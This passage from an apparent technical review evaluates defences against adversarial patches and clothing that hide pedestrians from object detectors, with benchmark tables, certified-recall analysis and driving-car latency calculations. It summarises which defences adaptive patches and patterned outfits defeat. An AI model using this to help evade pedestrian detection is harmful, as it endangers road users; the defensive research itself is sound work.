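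The difference arises because IoU can give two very different errors the same score. Suppose a patch covers 10,000 pixels. A mask that covers half of the patch and nothing else has an IoU of 0.5, as does a mask that covers the whole patch and 10,000 pixels outside it. The smaller mask leaves the attacker 5,000 pixels, while the larger mask leaves none but may hide part of the person. Segment and Complete tends to produce small masks that lie inside the patch, and PAD tends to produce large ones that extend into the background.

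Zheng and colleagues conclude that evaluations should use the AP of the attacked object. For the people in these images, this measure is a better guide than IoU, but it doesn't show when an oversized mask has covered a traffic sign or a cyclist.

### Patches that look natural

Generative models can produce patches that resemble ordinary pictures. The benchmark includes two methods that do this, and both produced a picture of a dog. In a separate comparison, AP without a defence was 73.48% and 71.23% with the dog patches, and between 33.89% and 44.41% with three kinds of artificial-looking patch. Segment and Complete almost never marked the dogs, so it changed AP by less than 0.2 points with either one. PAD helped most, raising AP by 9.67 and 13.36 points.

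These small gains are less alarming than they seem because the dog patches lower AP by only about 20 points, from about 93% on clean images, so there is little for a defence to recover. Segment and Complete finds part of the patch made by T-SEA, a method whose patches look artificial, but AP afterwards is only 48.79%, compared with 73.47% for the first dog patch. An attacker who wants to evade the detector would do better with the T-SEA patch, although people are less likely to find the dog patches suspicious.

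Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between natural-looking and artificial-looking patches, although earlier work had attributed the difficulty of defending against natural-looking patches to their lack of sharp variations. They then compared the patches using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart two collections of images are in the features of a trained network. The artificial-looking patches were close to one another and the natural-looking ones were further away, so a defence trained mainly on artificial-looking patches would have learned little about natural-looking ones. The patches that a method called TC-EGA made for YOLOv2 support this explanation, because they look artificial but lie far from the rest, and they too got past NAPGuard and Adversarial YOLO.

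Training on more varied patches helped, as would be expected if unfamiliarity is the problem. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on their collection and tested each against seven kinds of patch, two of them left out of the training. AP rose by 15.09 points on average, with gains of about 29 points for the two unfamiliar kinds and about 10 for the other five. A large part of the gain on the unfamiliar kinds came from Segment and Complete, which rose from 4.17% to 71.29% against a patch designed for clothing. Adversarial YOLO only improved from 18.29% to 22.36% against the same patch. The attackers in this test didn't adapt to the retrained defences.

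*The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) measured the same weakness in a simpler task, deciding whether an image contains a patch. When they trained and tested on the same patch, their best combination of network and classifier was correct about 99% of the time. When they trained on one patch and tested on nine others, the best accuracy was 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet. Adding image noise that the classifier hadn't seen in training lowered accuracy by another five to six percentage points.

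### Certified defences in the same test

Zheng and colleagues included ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard in a test with one, two or three T-SEA patches. The table shows AP@0.5 for people.

| Defence | YOLOv3, 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | Faster R-CNN, 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.20% | 29.83% | 27.14% | 43.67% | 41.04% | 36.52% |
| NutNet | 87.42% | 84.04% | 82.09% | 86.12% | 83.57% | 81.42% |
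| NAPGuard | 87.37% | 85.23% | 83.10% | 85.92% | 84.14% | 81.35% |
| PAD | 86.57% | 80.24% | 81.31% | 84.74% | 81.31% | 80.94% |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.16% | 68.91% | none | 71.45% | 71.03% | none |
| DetectorGuard | 68.50% | 68.32% | none | 70.63% | 70.04% | none |
| Segment and Complete | 61.92% | 58.51% | 57.33% | 67.35% | 65.62% | 61.39% |

With one patch and YOLOv3, ObjectSeeker scores 18 points below NutNet but above Segment and Complete. Part of the gap to NutNet comes from the metric, AP@0.5. When the patch is on a person, ObjectSeeker often returns a box around only the visible part. This box satisfies ObjectSeeker's certificate, but its IoU may be too low for AP@0.5, in which case the person counts as missed and the box as a false positive. DetectorGuard's score is harder to interpret, because it returns an alarm and no boxes when it detects a hidden object. Withholding boxes could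 hardly raise AP from 32.20% to 68.50%, so the benchmark presumably counts alarms towards the score.

Even with a better measure, the scores wouldn't show which defence is safer against an unknown patch. Let $s(x,p)$ be 1 if the defended detector finds object $x$ despite patch $p$, and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be every patch in the threat model and $\mathcal{T}$ the few that a researcher tests. Then

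$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} s(x,p)\right] \;\le\; \min_{p \in \mathcal{T}} \mathbb{E}_x\left[s(x,p)\right] \;\le\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{T}} \mathbb{E}_x\left[s(x,p)\right]$$

The left-hand side is the share of objects that no permitted patch can hide, and certified recall is a proven lower bound on that share. The middle is recall under the worst of the tested patches, and the right-hand side is mean recall over all of them.

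The three values can differ widely. Suppose a test has two pedestrians and two patches, and each patch hides a different pedestrian. Recall is 50% under either patch, so the mean and the worst tested case are both 50%. The left-hand side is zero, because neither pedestrian is detected under both patches.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) notes that ObjectSeeker's certificate covers every attack within its threat model. ObjectSeeker's benchmark score of 69.16%, however, describes only one kind of patch. A measurement can show how often a particular printed shirt hides its wearer, but showing that no patch of a given size can hide a particular pedestrian requires a certificate. NutNet has no certificate, so even a high AP cannot support that claim.

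### Attackers who know the defence

To train a patch, an attacker repeatedly calculates the gradient, a set of values showing how a small change to each pixel would alter the detector's output. An ordinary attack includes only the detector in this calculation, while an adaptive attack also includes the defence, so that the patch still works after the defence has processed the image.

Attackers can evade a learned patch finder fairly easily because it is also a neural network. They can use gradients to find patterns that it misses, just as they do to fool the detector. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, adaptive patches easily bypassed Segment and Complete, while PAD's performance hardly changed.

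PAD's result has two possible explanations. A patch that matches its surroundings closely enough to evade PAD may no longer work against the detector. Or the attack may have been too weak, in which case a better one might succeed. PAD outlines patches with Segment Anything, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't trace gradients through that step, so they attacked PAD indirectly by making the patch resemble its surroundings.

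Random components cause similar uncertainty. DIFFender's diffusion model produces a slightly different result each time, so the gradient from one run doesn't reliably predict the gradient from the next. Zheng and colleagues found DIFFender less susceptible than NutNet and attributed this to its randomness. But attackers already average over random positions and lighting when they train a patch, and they can average over a defence's random choices too. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned that defences which obscure their gradients give a false sense of security. Obscuring the gradient makes an effective patch harder to find but doesn't show that none exists.

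Jedi and Z-mask also held up relatively well, for a more convincing reason. Jedi looks for high entropy and Z-mask for unusually strong activations. Both properties help a patch work, so an attacker who suppresses them weakens the patch. Local gradient smoothing lacks this advantage, since a smooth patch can still be effective. However, "relatively robust" only means that knowing the defence gains the attacker little. Both defences had mean scores below 60% even against attackers who did not account for them.

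Results also depend on who designs the attack. Zheng and colleagues reused the adaptive attacks from the developers' own papers for five of the defences and designed new ones for the rest. In a separate evaluation, *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, ICCV 2025) reports an AP of 57.1% for Segment and Complete under adaptive attack, compared with 37.3% for the undefended Faster R-CNN. By that measurement, the defence still offers substantial protection.

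### When the pattern covers the body

A larger patch gives the attacker more pixels and hides more of the person. In the benchmark, the defences found large patches more easily but protected people from them less well. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how patch size affects feature norm clipping, a defence that limits unusually strong activations inside the detector. At the usual patch size, it kept Faster R-CNN's AP above 53%, compared with 37.30% without a defence. When they made the patch 1.5 times as wide and as high, an adaptive attack removed the entire benefit. AP stayed above 60% against enlarged patches made without accounting for the defence, so a test without an adaptive attacker would have missed the problem.

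Clothes can cover most of the body and are less conspicuous than a large board. The researchers optimised a pattern for a shirt and trousers using a computer model of a person seen from many angles. They trained it against three versions of Faster R-CNN at once: the ordinary detector, one with feature norm clipping, and one with adversarial training, meaning it was trained on images that included attacks. After having the clothes made, they filmed two people turning around in them.

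The clothes hid the wearer from the undefended detector in 96.09% of frames. With each of nine defences, the rate was:

| Defence | Frames in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 64.84% |
| IDBD (entropy and gradients) | 69.53% |
| Universal defensive frame | 81.25% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 82.81% |
| Jedi | 87.50% |
| APE (unusual features) | 94.53% |
| Segment and Complete | 96.09% |
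| NAPGuard | 96.09% |
| Feature norm clipping | 98.44% |

The pattern was trained against only two of these defences, so the other seven failed against clothes that weren't designed to beat them. For this outfit and three others, Segment and Complete and NAPGuard had exactly the same rate as the undefended detector, so they probably masked little or nothing. Seen from the front, the outfit succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence. The study didn't include PAD or NutNet, the two defences with the highest mean scores in the benchmark.

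Masking defences assume that the patch leaves enough of the object visible, which is not true here. A mask that covers the whole pattern still removes the attacker's influence, but it leaves only a head, two hands and a pair of shoes visible. The detector has to recognise a person from those, however accurately the defence locates the pattern. ObjectSeeker has the same difficulty, since any half of the image that excludes the clothes also excludes nearly all of the wearer.

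When clothes had a random pattern that wasn't designed to deceive a detector, the undefended Faster R-CNN had an AP of 88.52%. Segment and Complete reduced that to 48.46%, although most of the other defences barely changed it. A pedestrian in a boldly patterned tracksuit could therefore be harder to detect with Segment and Complete than without it.

### Training the detector to resist

Adversarial training does better against such clothes because it doesn't remove anything from the image. The detector learns to recognise people despite the pattern. PBCAT is a version of this method for object detectors, and its training objective resembles MaskNet's:

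$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta_p,\,\delta_g} L\bigl(f_\theta(\mathrm{Apply}(\delta_p \odot M,\, x) + \delta_g),\, y\bigr)\right]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the detector with weights $\theta$, $x$ is the image, $y$ is the set of true boxes and $L$ is the detector's error. The attack optimises a patch $\delta_p$ and a faint disturbance $\delta_g$ of the whole image together to increase $L$, while training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce it.

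The method puts the patch at a random place within an object's box, because the detector could learn to use a patch in a fixed place to locate the object. It then divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half that affect the error most as the map $M$. On average, half of the objects receive no patch, so that the detector also trains on ordinary ones. The faint disturbance changes each colour value by at most 4/255. It prepares the detector for patterns that cover a large area, without destroying the object as a large unrestricted patch would.

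Li and colleagues compared PBCAT with other defences on Faster R-CNN, using attackers who knew each defence. AdvPatch is Thys and colleagues' attack, AdvTexture covers clothes with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT makes the pattern look like camouflage. The figures are AP@0.5 for people.

| Defence | Clean images | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
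| Segment and Complete | 96.2% | 57.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Jedi | 92.3% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 47.0% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Training on faint disturbances only | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

PBCAT beats Jedi by 13 points against the patch. Masking is nearly useless against the clothes, while PBCAT keeps more than half of the AP. PBCAT loses only 0.8 points on clean images. Its training must include the faint disturbance as well as the square patches. When Li and colleagues trained with square patches alone, AP was 35.4% against AdvPatch and below 2% against both kinds of clothing.

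The results are less even on other detectors. With FCOS, a single-pass model, PBCAT raised AP against AdvPatch only from 53.9% to 58.0%, and reached 26.0% against AdvCaT. With DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, it reached 56.8% against AdvCaT but 16.8% against AdvTexture. The comparison leaves out PAD and NutNet, and the evidence from real clothes is four videos. PBCAT also has no certificate and requires retraining the detector, whereas most masking defences work with an existing one.

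An attacker can respond to a retrained detector with a new patch. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, tested several rounds of attack and retraining with YOLOv10. A first-order patch attacks the ordinary detector. The defender trains on that patch, the attacker makes a second-order patch for the retrained detector, and so on. When trained only on the latest patch, the detector lost some of its resistance to older ones. Keeping all earlier patches in the training set helped, but new patches still lowered AP, and retraining restored it only partly. Some later patches also worked better than first-order ones on 21 detectors that were not used in these rounds.

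Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough. But their detectors trained on only a few finished patches, with one or three new ones per round. PBCAT updates its patches throughout training, so the detector can't just memorise a few patterns. Bayer and colleagues urge caution because different settings might produce stronger patches and, at 3.5 hours per patch, they couldn't run enough rounds to establish a trend.

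Masking and adversarial training can also work together. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, use a wavelet transform, which measures how much neighbouring parts of an image differ at several scales. For two neighbouring values $a$ and $b$, one step calculates

$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{b-a}{\sqrt{2}}$$

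The second value captures fine detail, and repeating the step on the first value captures coarser detail. Their defence blurs every area where the differences exceed a threshold at any scale, then passes the image to an adversarially trained detector. Strong patterns trigger the blurring, and the detector is trained to resist faint ones. They report an AP 21.73% above earlier defences under attacks designed for this combination. However, they based the threshold on a comparison of only ten adversarial patterns with 16 ordinary pieces of image, and they acknowledge that a conspicuous T-shirt can contain similar detail.

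### What a sound test includes

Every attack in a test needs a harmless counterpart of the same size. Bayer and colleagues placed plain grey patches on people and found that covering part of the body lowered YOLOv10's AP from 0.59 to 0.52. Only the loss beyond that comes from the adversarial pattern. Kumar and Agarwal found that YOLOv8's mAP was 36.69% on clean images, 33.41% with a patch, and 15.87% with a patch and image noise. They call this combination dangerous, but they don't report a score for noise alone as a control, and the noise may account for most of the drop.

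The attacker must know the defence and target the complete system. If a component blocks the gradient or behaves randomly, the test should include attacks that work despite this. Two checks can expose a weak attack. First, an adaptive patch should do at least as much damage as one made without knowledge of the defence. Second, detection should fail as the patch grows to cover the whole object, because none of the object is then visible. If AP still stays high, the attack or the measurement is faulty.

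Tests should include kinds of patches that the developers didn't use for training, several sizes and shapes, more than one patch at a time, and full clothing. Results should give the worst case for each detector as well as the mean. Where a certificate exists, certified recall for the same objects should appear beside the measured score.

The definition of a successful attack needs to match the purpose of the test. Zhang and colleagues counted their clothes as successful if no "person" box with a confidence above 0.5 had an IoU above 0.5, so the attack still succeeded if the detector drew a confident box around the head alone. For appearing attacks, Ma and colleagues counted any false box as a success if it had a confidence above 0.3 and overlapped the patch with an IoU of 0.1. Changing the confidence or IoU threshold changes the success rate even when the defence stays the same.

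A test for cars also has to use video. It has to report how often the defended detector misses a pedestrian at each distance, and how many misses occur in a row while the car can still stop. It should include ordinary street scenes with posters, shop windows and patterned clothes, and count every pedestrian, cyclist and sign that the defence itself hides.

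## Running a masking defence in a vehicle

Researchers developed most masking defences on single photographs, often without a limit on computing time. In a car, the defence has to process images as fast as the camera produces them, on a computer that the car carries and powers. It also has to work on pedestrians who appear only a few dozen pixels tall.

### How far the car travels while the defence computes

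At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 metres per second, so every extra 100 milliseconds of computing time adds 1.4 metres to its stopping distance. Braking alone takes 16 metres at a hard deceleration of 6 m/s².

ObjectSeeker runs a detector on half-masked copies of the image and, with its default of 30 lines per axis, needs 121 runs per frame. Xiang and colleagues timed a lighter version with 10 lines per axis, or 41 runs. On one NVIDIA RTX A4000 graphics card, it took 771 milliseconds to process each 1,280-pixel image. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 11 metres in that time. Using eight cards reduced the time to 117 milliseconds, and also shrinking the images to 640 pixels reduced it to 40 milliseconds, or 25 frames per second.

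Certified recall fell only from 58.8% to 58.4% with the smaller images. Those values match ObjectSeeker's results for a patch far from the object. Fewer lines should matter more for a patch on the object, because the mask then removes more of the object along with the patch. Shrinking the images further, to 320 pixels, reduced certified recall to 41.2%.

If computing time grows in proportion to the number of runs, the default version would take about 117 milliseconds on eight cards with small images, and 2.3 seconds on one card with large ones. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.6 metres in the first case and 32 metres in the second. Eight of these cards can draw more than a kilowatt.

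Slow processing also delays the tracker. At 117 milliseconds per frame, the car processes 8.5 frames per second instead of 20. A tracker that needs four detections in a row then takes 0.47 seconds to confirm a new pedestrian, during which the car travels 6.5 metres, compared with 2.8 metres at the full frame rate.

DetectorGuard, which adds an alarm to an ordinary detector, needs much less computation. On street images, Xiang and Mittal measured 55.8 milliseconds for YOLOv4 alone and 56.2 milliseconds with the defence running on a second graphics card. On a single card, the total would be about 101 milliseconds. When Xiang and colleagues compared DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker at equal running times, DetectorGuard certified more objects if that time was below about 20 times the detector's own, and ObjectSeeker certified more above that.

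The empirical defences vary even more in speed. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, Segment and Complete was the fastest, taking tens of milliseconds per image. NutNet, which had the highest mean score, was also among the fastest. PAD scored almost as well but took about 30 seconds per image, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel more than 400 metres.

### Defending only some of the frames

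Xiang and colleagues suggest that a real-time system could apply ObjectSeeker to only some frames. Xiang and Mittal suggest the same for DetectorGuard, which would also raise fewer false alarms that way. Whether running a defence on only some frames works depends on the tracker.

Suppose the camera records 20 frames per second and the car runs the defence on every fifth frame. A patch hides a pedestrian from the ordinary detector in every frame, but the defended detector finds the pedestrian every time it runs, which is four times a second. Apollo's tracker deletes an object only after six consecutive misses, so it would keep a pedestrian it was already tracking through the four-frame gaps between detections. But it needs four consecutive detections to start a track, and on this schedule it never gets more than one. The tracker would therefore never report a pedestrian who wears the patch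 from the start to the planner.

The designers could let a single detection from a defended frame start a track. The car would then wait at most a quarter of a second for the next defended frame, travelling 3.5 metres at 50 km/h. However, a false detection in that frame would also start a track, and the undefended frames couldn't reliably correct it, because a real pedestrian hidden by a patch would be missing from them too.

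Another option is to run the defence on several frames in a row whenever the defended detector finds something that the ordinary one missed. This gives the tracker its four detections and keeps the average amount of computation low. The car's computer would still have to be fast enough for those bursts, and an attacker could cause them at will.

### Certified recall on street images

Researchers tested both certified defences on the KITTI street images. They merged the labels into cars, pedestrians and cyclists and set the detectors to a clean recall of 80%. The first two rows of the table come from Xiang and Mittal, and the others come from Xiang and colleagues, who used a larger patch. The ObjectSeeker figures include a guarantee for the class label.

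| Defence and detector | Patch size | Clean AP | Clean images with a false alarm | Certified recall, far-patch | Close-patch | Over-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard, YOLOv4 | 0.6% | 92.4% | 1.7% | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% |
| DetectorGuard, Faster R-CNN | 0.6% | 89.1% | 1.4% | 31.6% | 11.0% | 2.1% |
| DetectorGuard, YOLOR | 1% | 93.0% | 0.2% | 24.2% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| DetectorGuard, Swin | 1% | 89.4% | 0.1% | 23.9% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
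| ObjectSeeker, YOLOR | 1% | 92.9% | no alarm | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |
| ObjectSeeker, Swin | 1% | 89.4% | no alarm | 68.8% | 43.7% | 10.5% |

ObjectSeeker barely reduces performance on clean images, where the undefended detectors reach 93.2% and 89.5%. With YOLOR, its certified recall against a far-patch is even higher than the clean recall of 80%. This is possible because a clean detection needs an IoU above 0.5, while the certificate requires only some overlap with the object.

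ObjectSeeker certifies only about one object in ten on KITTI when the patch is on the object, compared with nearly one in five on the VOC photographs. Small objects are probably the main reason. Xiang and Mittal found that 44.6% of KITTI objects have a smaller area than their 0.6% patch, and 75.9% have less than four times its area. The published figures combine all three classes. KITTI contains far more cars than pedestrians, so the figure for pedestrians alone could be quite different.

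### Patch sizes in metres

An attacker prints a patch of a fixed size in metres, but the certificates specify its size as a percentage of the image. The two are related by the camera's focal length $f$, measured in pixels. A square patch that is $w$ metres wide and $Z$ metres away appears $fw/Z$ pixels wide. In an image of $W$ by $H$ pixels, it fills the share

$$\frac{(fw/Z)^2}{WH}$$

A typical KITTI image measures 1,242 by 375 pixels and has a focal length of 721 pixels. A square patch covering 1% of the image is 68 pixels wide. The table compares that patch with a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and a sticker half a metre wide.

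| Distance | Height of the pedestrian | Width of the sticker | Share of the image the sticker fills | Real width of a 1% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 245 pixels | 72 pixels | 1.12% | 0.5 m |
| 10 m | 123 pixels | 36 pixels | 0.28% | 0.9 m |
| 20 m | 61 pixels | 18 pixels | 0.07% | 1.9 m |
| 30 m | 41 pixels | 12 pixels | 0.03% | 2.8 m |

At 30 metres, a 1% patch corresponds to a board 2.8 metres wide and high. From 18 metres onwards, the board is taller than the pedestrian and can cover them completely, and no camera defence can certify a hidden object. A car at 50 km/h needs 16 metres to stop if it brakes hard and 28 metres if it brakes more gently, at 3.4 m/s². Over much of the range where the car has to decide, pedestrians therefore fail the over-patch test because of the assumed patch size, whichever camera defence is used.

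The same assumption can underestimate the size of a patch close to the car. A half-metre sticker fills more than 1% of the image once it is within 5.3 metres, so the published certificate no longer covers it.

The over-patch figure of 10.3% is thus weak evidence of how the defence would perform on a pedestrian with a half-metre patch on their jacket. A more useful test would fix the patch size in metres and convert it to pixels based on each object's distance. Researchers could get the distances from KITTI's lidar data.

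Such a test could still give poor results for distant pedestrians. With 30 lines per axis, ObjectSeeker's horizontal lines are about 12 pixels apart in a KITTI image. Suppose a pedestrian 30 metres away wears the half-metre sticker on the chest, with 0.8 metres of body below it. That lower part is 19 pixels high, and the nearest line below the sticker may cut off up to 12 of them, leaving the detector to recognise a person from 7 pixels of leg. At 15 metres, at least 26 pixels would remain. More lines would help but would require more detector runs.

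A far-patch must be more than 124 pixels from the object horizontally and 38 pixels vertically, which at a distance of 30 metres is 5.2 metres to the side and 1.6 metres up or down. The 82.3% far-patch result therefore applies to something like a poster on a distant wall, not to a sticker on the parked car beside the pedestrian.

### Comparing successive frames

Some defences were designed for vehicles or small computers from the start. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) introduced ADAV, an early defence that uses the previous frames of a driving video. ADAV works on the basis that the view from a car usually contains much the same objects, in much the same places, as half a second earlier.

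ADAV calculates the mean squared difference between all 25,200 candidate boxes that YOLOv5 produces for a frame and those it produced half a second earlier. The difference averaged 25.5 (standard deviation 6.2) between two clean frames and 46.9 (standard deviation 4.7) when the second frame contained a patch.

If the difference exceeds a threshold, ADAV calculates how much each pixel of the new frame contributes to it. It adds up these contributions in squares of 20 by 20 pixels and masks every square whose total $s$ is unusually high:

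$$s > \tilde{s} + \lambda Q$$

Here $\tilde{s}$ is the median of the totals, $Q$ is their interquartile range, and $\lambda$ is a constant set in advance. The detector then runs again on the masked frame. ADAV stores the result as a reference for later frames.

Mu tested ADAV on 100 dashcam videos, each with and without a digitally added patch, using one NVIDIA T4 card.

| Defence | mAP with a patch | mAP on clean video | Frames per second with a patch | Frames per second on clean video |
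|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 46% | 63 | 63 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 30% | 38% | 35 | 35 |
| ADAV | 36% | 44% | 20 | 56 |

ADAV recovered more than half of the mAP lost to attacks. It slowed the processing of clean video only slightly, because it usually skips masking on those frames. Under attack it ran at 20 frames per second, which could still match the frame rate of many cameras.

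ADAV worked much better on large patches. It flagged 95% of frames in which the patch was more than 0.8 times its training size, but only 52% of those with a smaller patch. At that threshold, a patch fills about 6% of the image. On the KITTI camera, a half-metre sticker would reach that size only when it was about 2 metres from the car. Mu argues that small patches matter less because they do less damage. The reported accuracy, precision and recall also imply that ADAV flagged nearly one clean frame in five, although the effect on clean mAP was small.

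The test may also overstate ADAV's performance, because each patch appeared suddenly, at a random moment in the video, which causes a large jump between frames. A car normally approaches a patch from a distance, so the patch grows from a few pixels and its effect may build up slowly. The difference over half a second could then stay below the threshold, and ADAV would store the corrupted output as a clean reference.

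A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van also changes the detector's output abruptly. The pixels that contribute most to that change may belong to the pedestrian, so ADAV could mask the pedestrian. The evaluation doesn't report such cases separately or include an attacker who knows the defence.

### Cleaning images on a small computer

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence designed for the small computers in robots, cameras and vehicles. It runs on the CPU and leaves the GPU free for the detector.

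PatchBlock divides the image into small overlapping windows and calculates the mutual information between each window and its neighbours. For $N$ windows with $K$ neighbours each, this takes $N \times K$ calculations, instead of the $N^2$ or so needed to compare every window with every other one.

An isolation forest then picks out the unusual windows. It repeatedly splits the data in two until each item stands alone, and items that need few splits are probably outliers. The standard version splits at random, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues choose splits that separate the values well, so the search finishes sooner. Finally, PatchBlock uses singular value decomposition to break each suspicious window into components and keeps only the most important ones. This preserves the window's rough appearance but removes much of the adversarial detail.

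PAD looks for unusually low mutual information, whereas Chattopadhyay and colleagues found unusually high values in windows that overlap a patch. Both can occur, since two neighbouring windows inside the same busy pattern may have a lot in common. An isolation forest has the advantage of being able to flag both unusually low and unusually high values.

The researchers tested PatchBlock on two NVIDIA Jetson computers, with image classifiers and YOLOv4 for detecting people. They report that it recovered up to 77% of a model's accuracy and needed less time and energy per image than competing defences. The 77% figure is for the patch by Brown and colleagues, which attacks classifiers, so it doesn't measure how many hidden pedestrians a car would find.

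PatchBlock's selection step ranks the windows by how unusual they are and treats a fixed share as suspicious, so it alters part of every image, with or without a patch. An attacker might exploit this by placing other strange patterns nearby to use up the fixed share, leaving some of the patch untouched.

Running PatchBlock on a separate processor preserves the frame rate but doesn't remove the delay, because the detector can't start on a frame until PatchBlock has finished with it. If cleaning and detection take 40 milliseconds each, the car can clean one frame while analysing the previous one and still process 25 frames per second. But each result is 80 milliseconds old when it arrives, and by then the car has travelled 0.6 metres further than it would have without the defence.

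### Changing the detector instead of the image

*AdROD* (2026) proposes using a changing set of detectors instead of masking. This relies on the fact that a patch often works less well on a detector it wasn't trained on. This kind of defence doesn't need to cover any of the image, so it can't hide a pedestrian by masking the wrong area.

The benefit also depends on the tracker. Suppose a car chooses a detector at random for each frame, and a patch completely fools half of the detectors, so that it hides its wearer in half of all frames. A tracker with Apollo's settings would usually keep following a pedestrian it already tracks, but would often fail to start tracking a new one within the first second. Lowering the requirement for starting a track would help, but would also produce more phantom objects.

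Choosing detectors at random also prevents the long runs of misses that occur when one detector fails in the same way on many similar frames. But an attacker can train a patch against several detectors at once. The AdvAD patch was trained this way, and it also affected a detector not used in training. The detectors therefore need different weaknesses, and switching among them provides no certificate unless someone can prove that at least some of them will find the object.

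### What the car should do after an alarm

Returning control to the driver after a DetectorGuard alarm, as Xiang and Mittal suggest, takes too long when a pedestrian is nearby. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car normally starts a manoeuvre to stop safely. At 50 km/h, the car travels 139 metres in that time, so it has to react by itself if a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead.

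When the defence raises an alarm, the car could slow down while it checks its other sensors. With hard braking, it can stop in 6 metres from 30 km/h, compared with 16 metres from 50 km/h. But slowing from 50 to 30 km/h at a gentler 3.4 m/s² takes 18 metres, so slowing down mainly helps when the alarm comes early.

False alarms limit how strongly the car can react to an alarm. With YOLOv4, DetectorGuard raised a false alarm on 1.7% of clean KITTI images. At 20 frames per second, that would average one every three seconds. With YOLOR, the rate was 0.2%, or one every 25 seconds. These false alarms would probably come in clusters, since successive frames look alike, but a car still couldn't brake hard for each one.

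The car could wait for four alarms in a row, which takes 0.2 seconds, before reacting. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1.7% per frame would then lead to less than one false reaction in 100 hours of driving. They aren't independent, so the true number would be much higher.

This rule also leaves a gap in the guarantee. For a certified object, DetectorGuard guarantees either a box or an alarm in each frame. If the output alternates between the two, neither appears four times in a row, so the tracker ignores the boxes and the car ignores the alarms. The car should therefore keep a single count of frames that have either an alarm or a box at the suspicious place. This requires the position of the unexplained marks on DetectorGuard's map, which the published defence doesn't return.

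An alarm could also start a defence that needs more computation. If the car ran ObjectSeeker only after an alarm, a false alarm rate of 1.7% would add about two detector runs per frame on average. But the combination would keep DetectorGuard's low certified recall, which was 0.7% against a 1% patch on the object, because ObjectSeeker would never run if the attack didn't set off the alarm.

Attackers can set off alarms deliberately, so the car should slow down gradually when it can, and its operator should record where alarms recur.

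### Several cameras and end-to-end models

The basic argument for masking holds for any network, including one that combines several cameras or steers the car directly. The number of masks and the rule for combining the results depend on the network.

Many cars have cameras whose views overlap, and some systems merge all the views before detecting objects. If six cameras feed one network and a patch is visible in only one view, using ObjectSeeker's 120 masks on each camera takes 6 × 120 = 720 masked runs per frame. If the patch appears in two overlapping views, the defence has to mask both, and a single pair of cameras gives 120 × 120 = 14,400 combinations. Knowing how the cameras are mounted would rule out many of these, because a patch's position in one view limits where it can appear in the other.

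Using a separate detector for each camera avoids this problem, and a second view can help if the patch faces only one of the cameras. A telephoto camera also helps, because it makes a distant pedestrian larger in the image and leaves more of the person visible beside a mask.

Networks that store information from earlier frames are harder to protect. A patch visible in those frames may still influence the stored information after a mask covers it in the current frame. To remove that influence, the defence would have to mask the patch in each of those frames, and its position in the image changes between them.

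ObjectSeeker can accept a pedestrian found in only a few masked copies because it adds that box to its list of detections. End-to-end driving models have no such list, since they turn camera images directly into a path or a steering command. If 100 masked copies lead to "continue" and 20 lead to "brake", the car has to choose one. Choosing the more cautious command would protect hidden pedestrians, but the model may brake just because a mask covers half the road.

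The same difficulty arises with openpilot's estimate of the distance to the vehicle in front. A defence could take the shortest distance estimated from all the masked copies, but then an attacker could make the car brake by shortening the estimate from only one copy. Chen and colleagues tested other kinds of defence on openpilot, including adversarial training, image processing and diffusion models. For an end-to-end car, it may be more practical to run a separate, defended detector that can override the planned path when it detects someone in the way.

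### What regulations and standards require

UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to assess and manage the cyber security risks of each vehicle type. Its list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet against a gearbox sensor. A printed patch differs because the attacker never touches the car. But manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, so the regulation does not exempt patches.

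The regulation also requires a way to analyse attempted attacks afterwards. A car with a masking defence should therefore store the original frames as well as the masked ones, particularly if the defence fills the masked areas with realistic content.

ISO/SAE 21434 describes how engineers should identify cybersecurity threats and rate their risks, but doesn't prescribe particular technical solutions. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design isn't good enough for the situation, and it excludes cybersecurity threats. An ordinary poster that happens to confuse the detector therefore falls under ISO 21448, while a poster printed for that purpose falls under ISO/SAE 21434. A masking defence falls under both, because it responds to an attack but can also hide a pedestrian when there is no attack.

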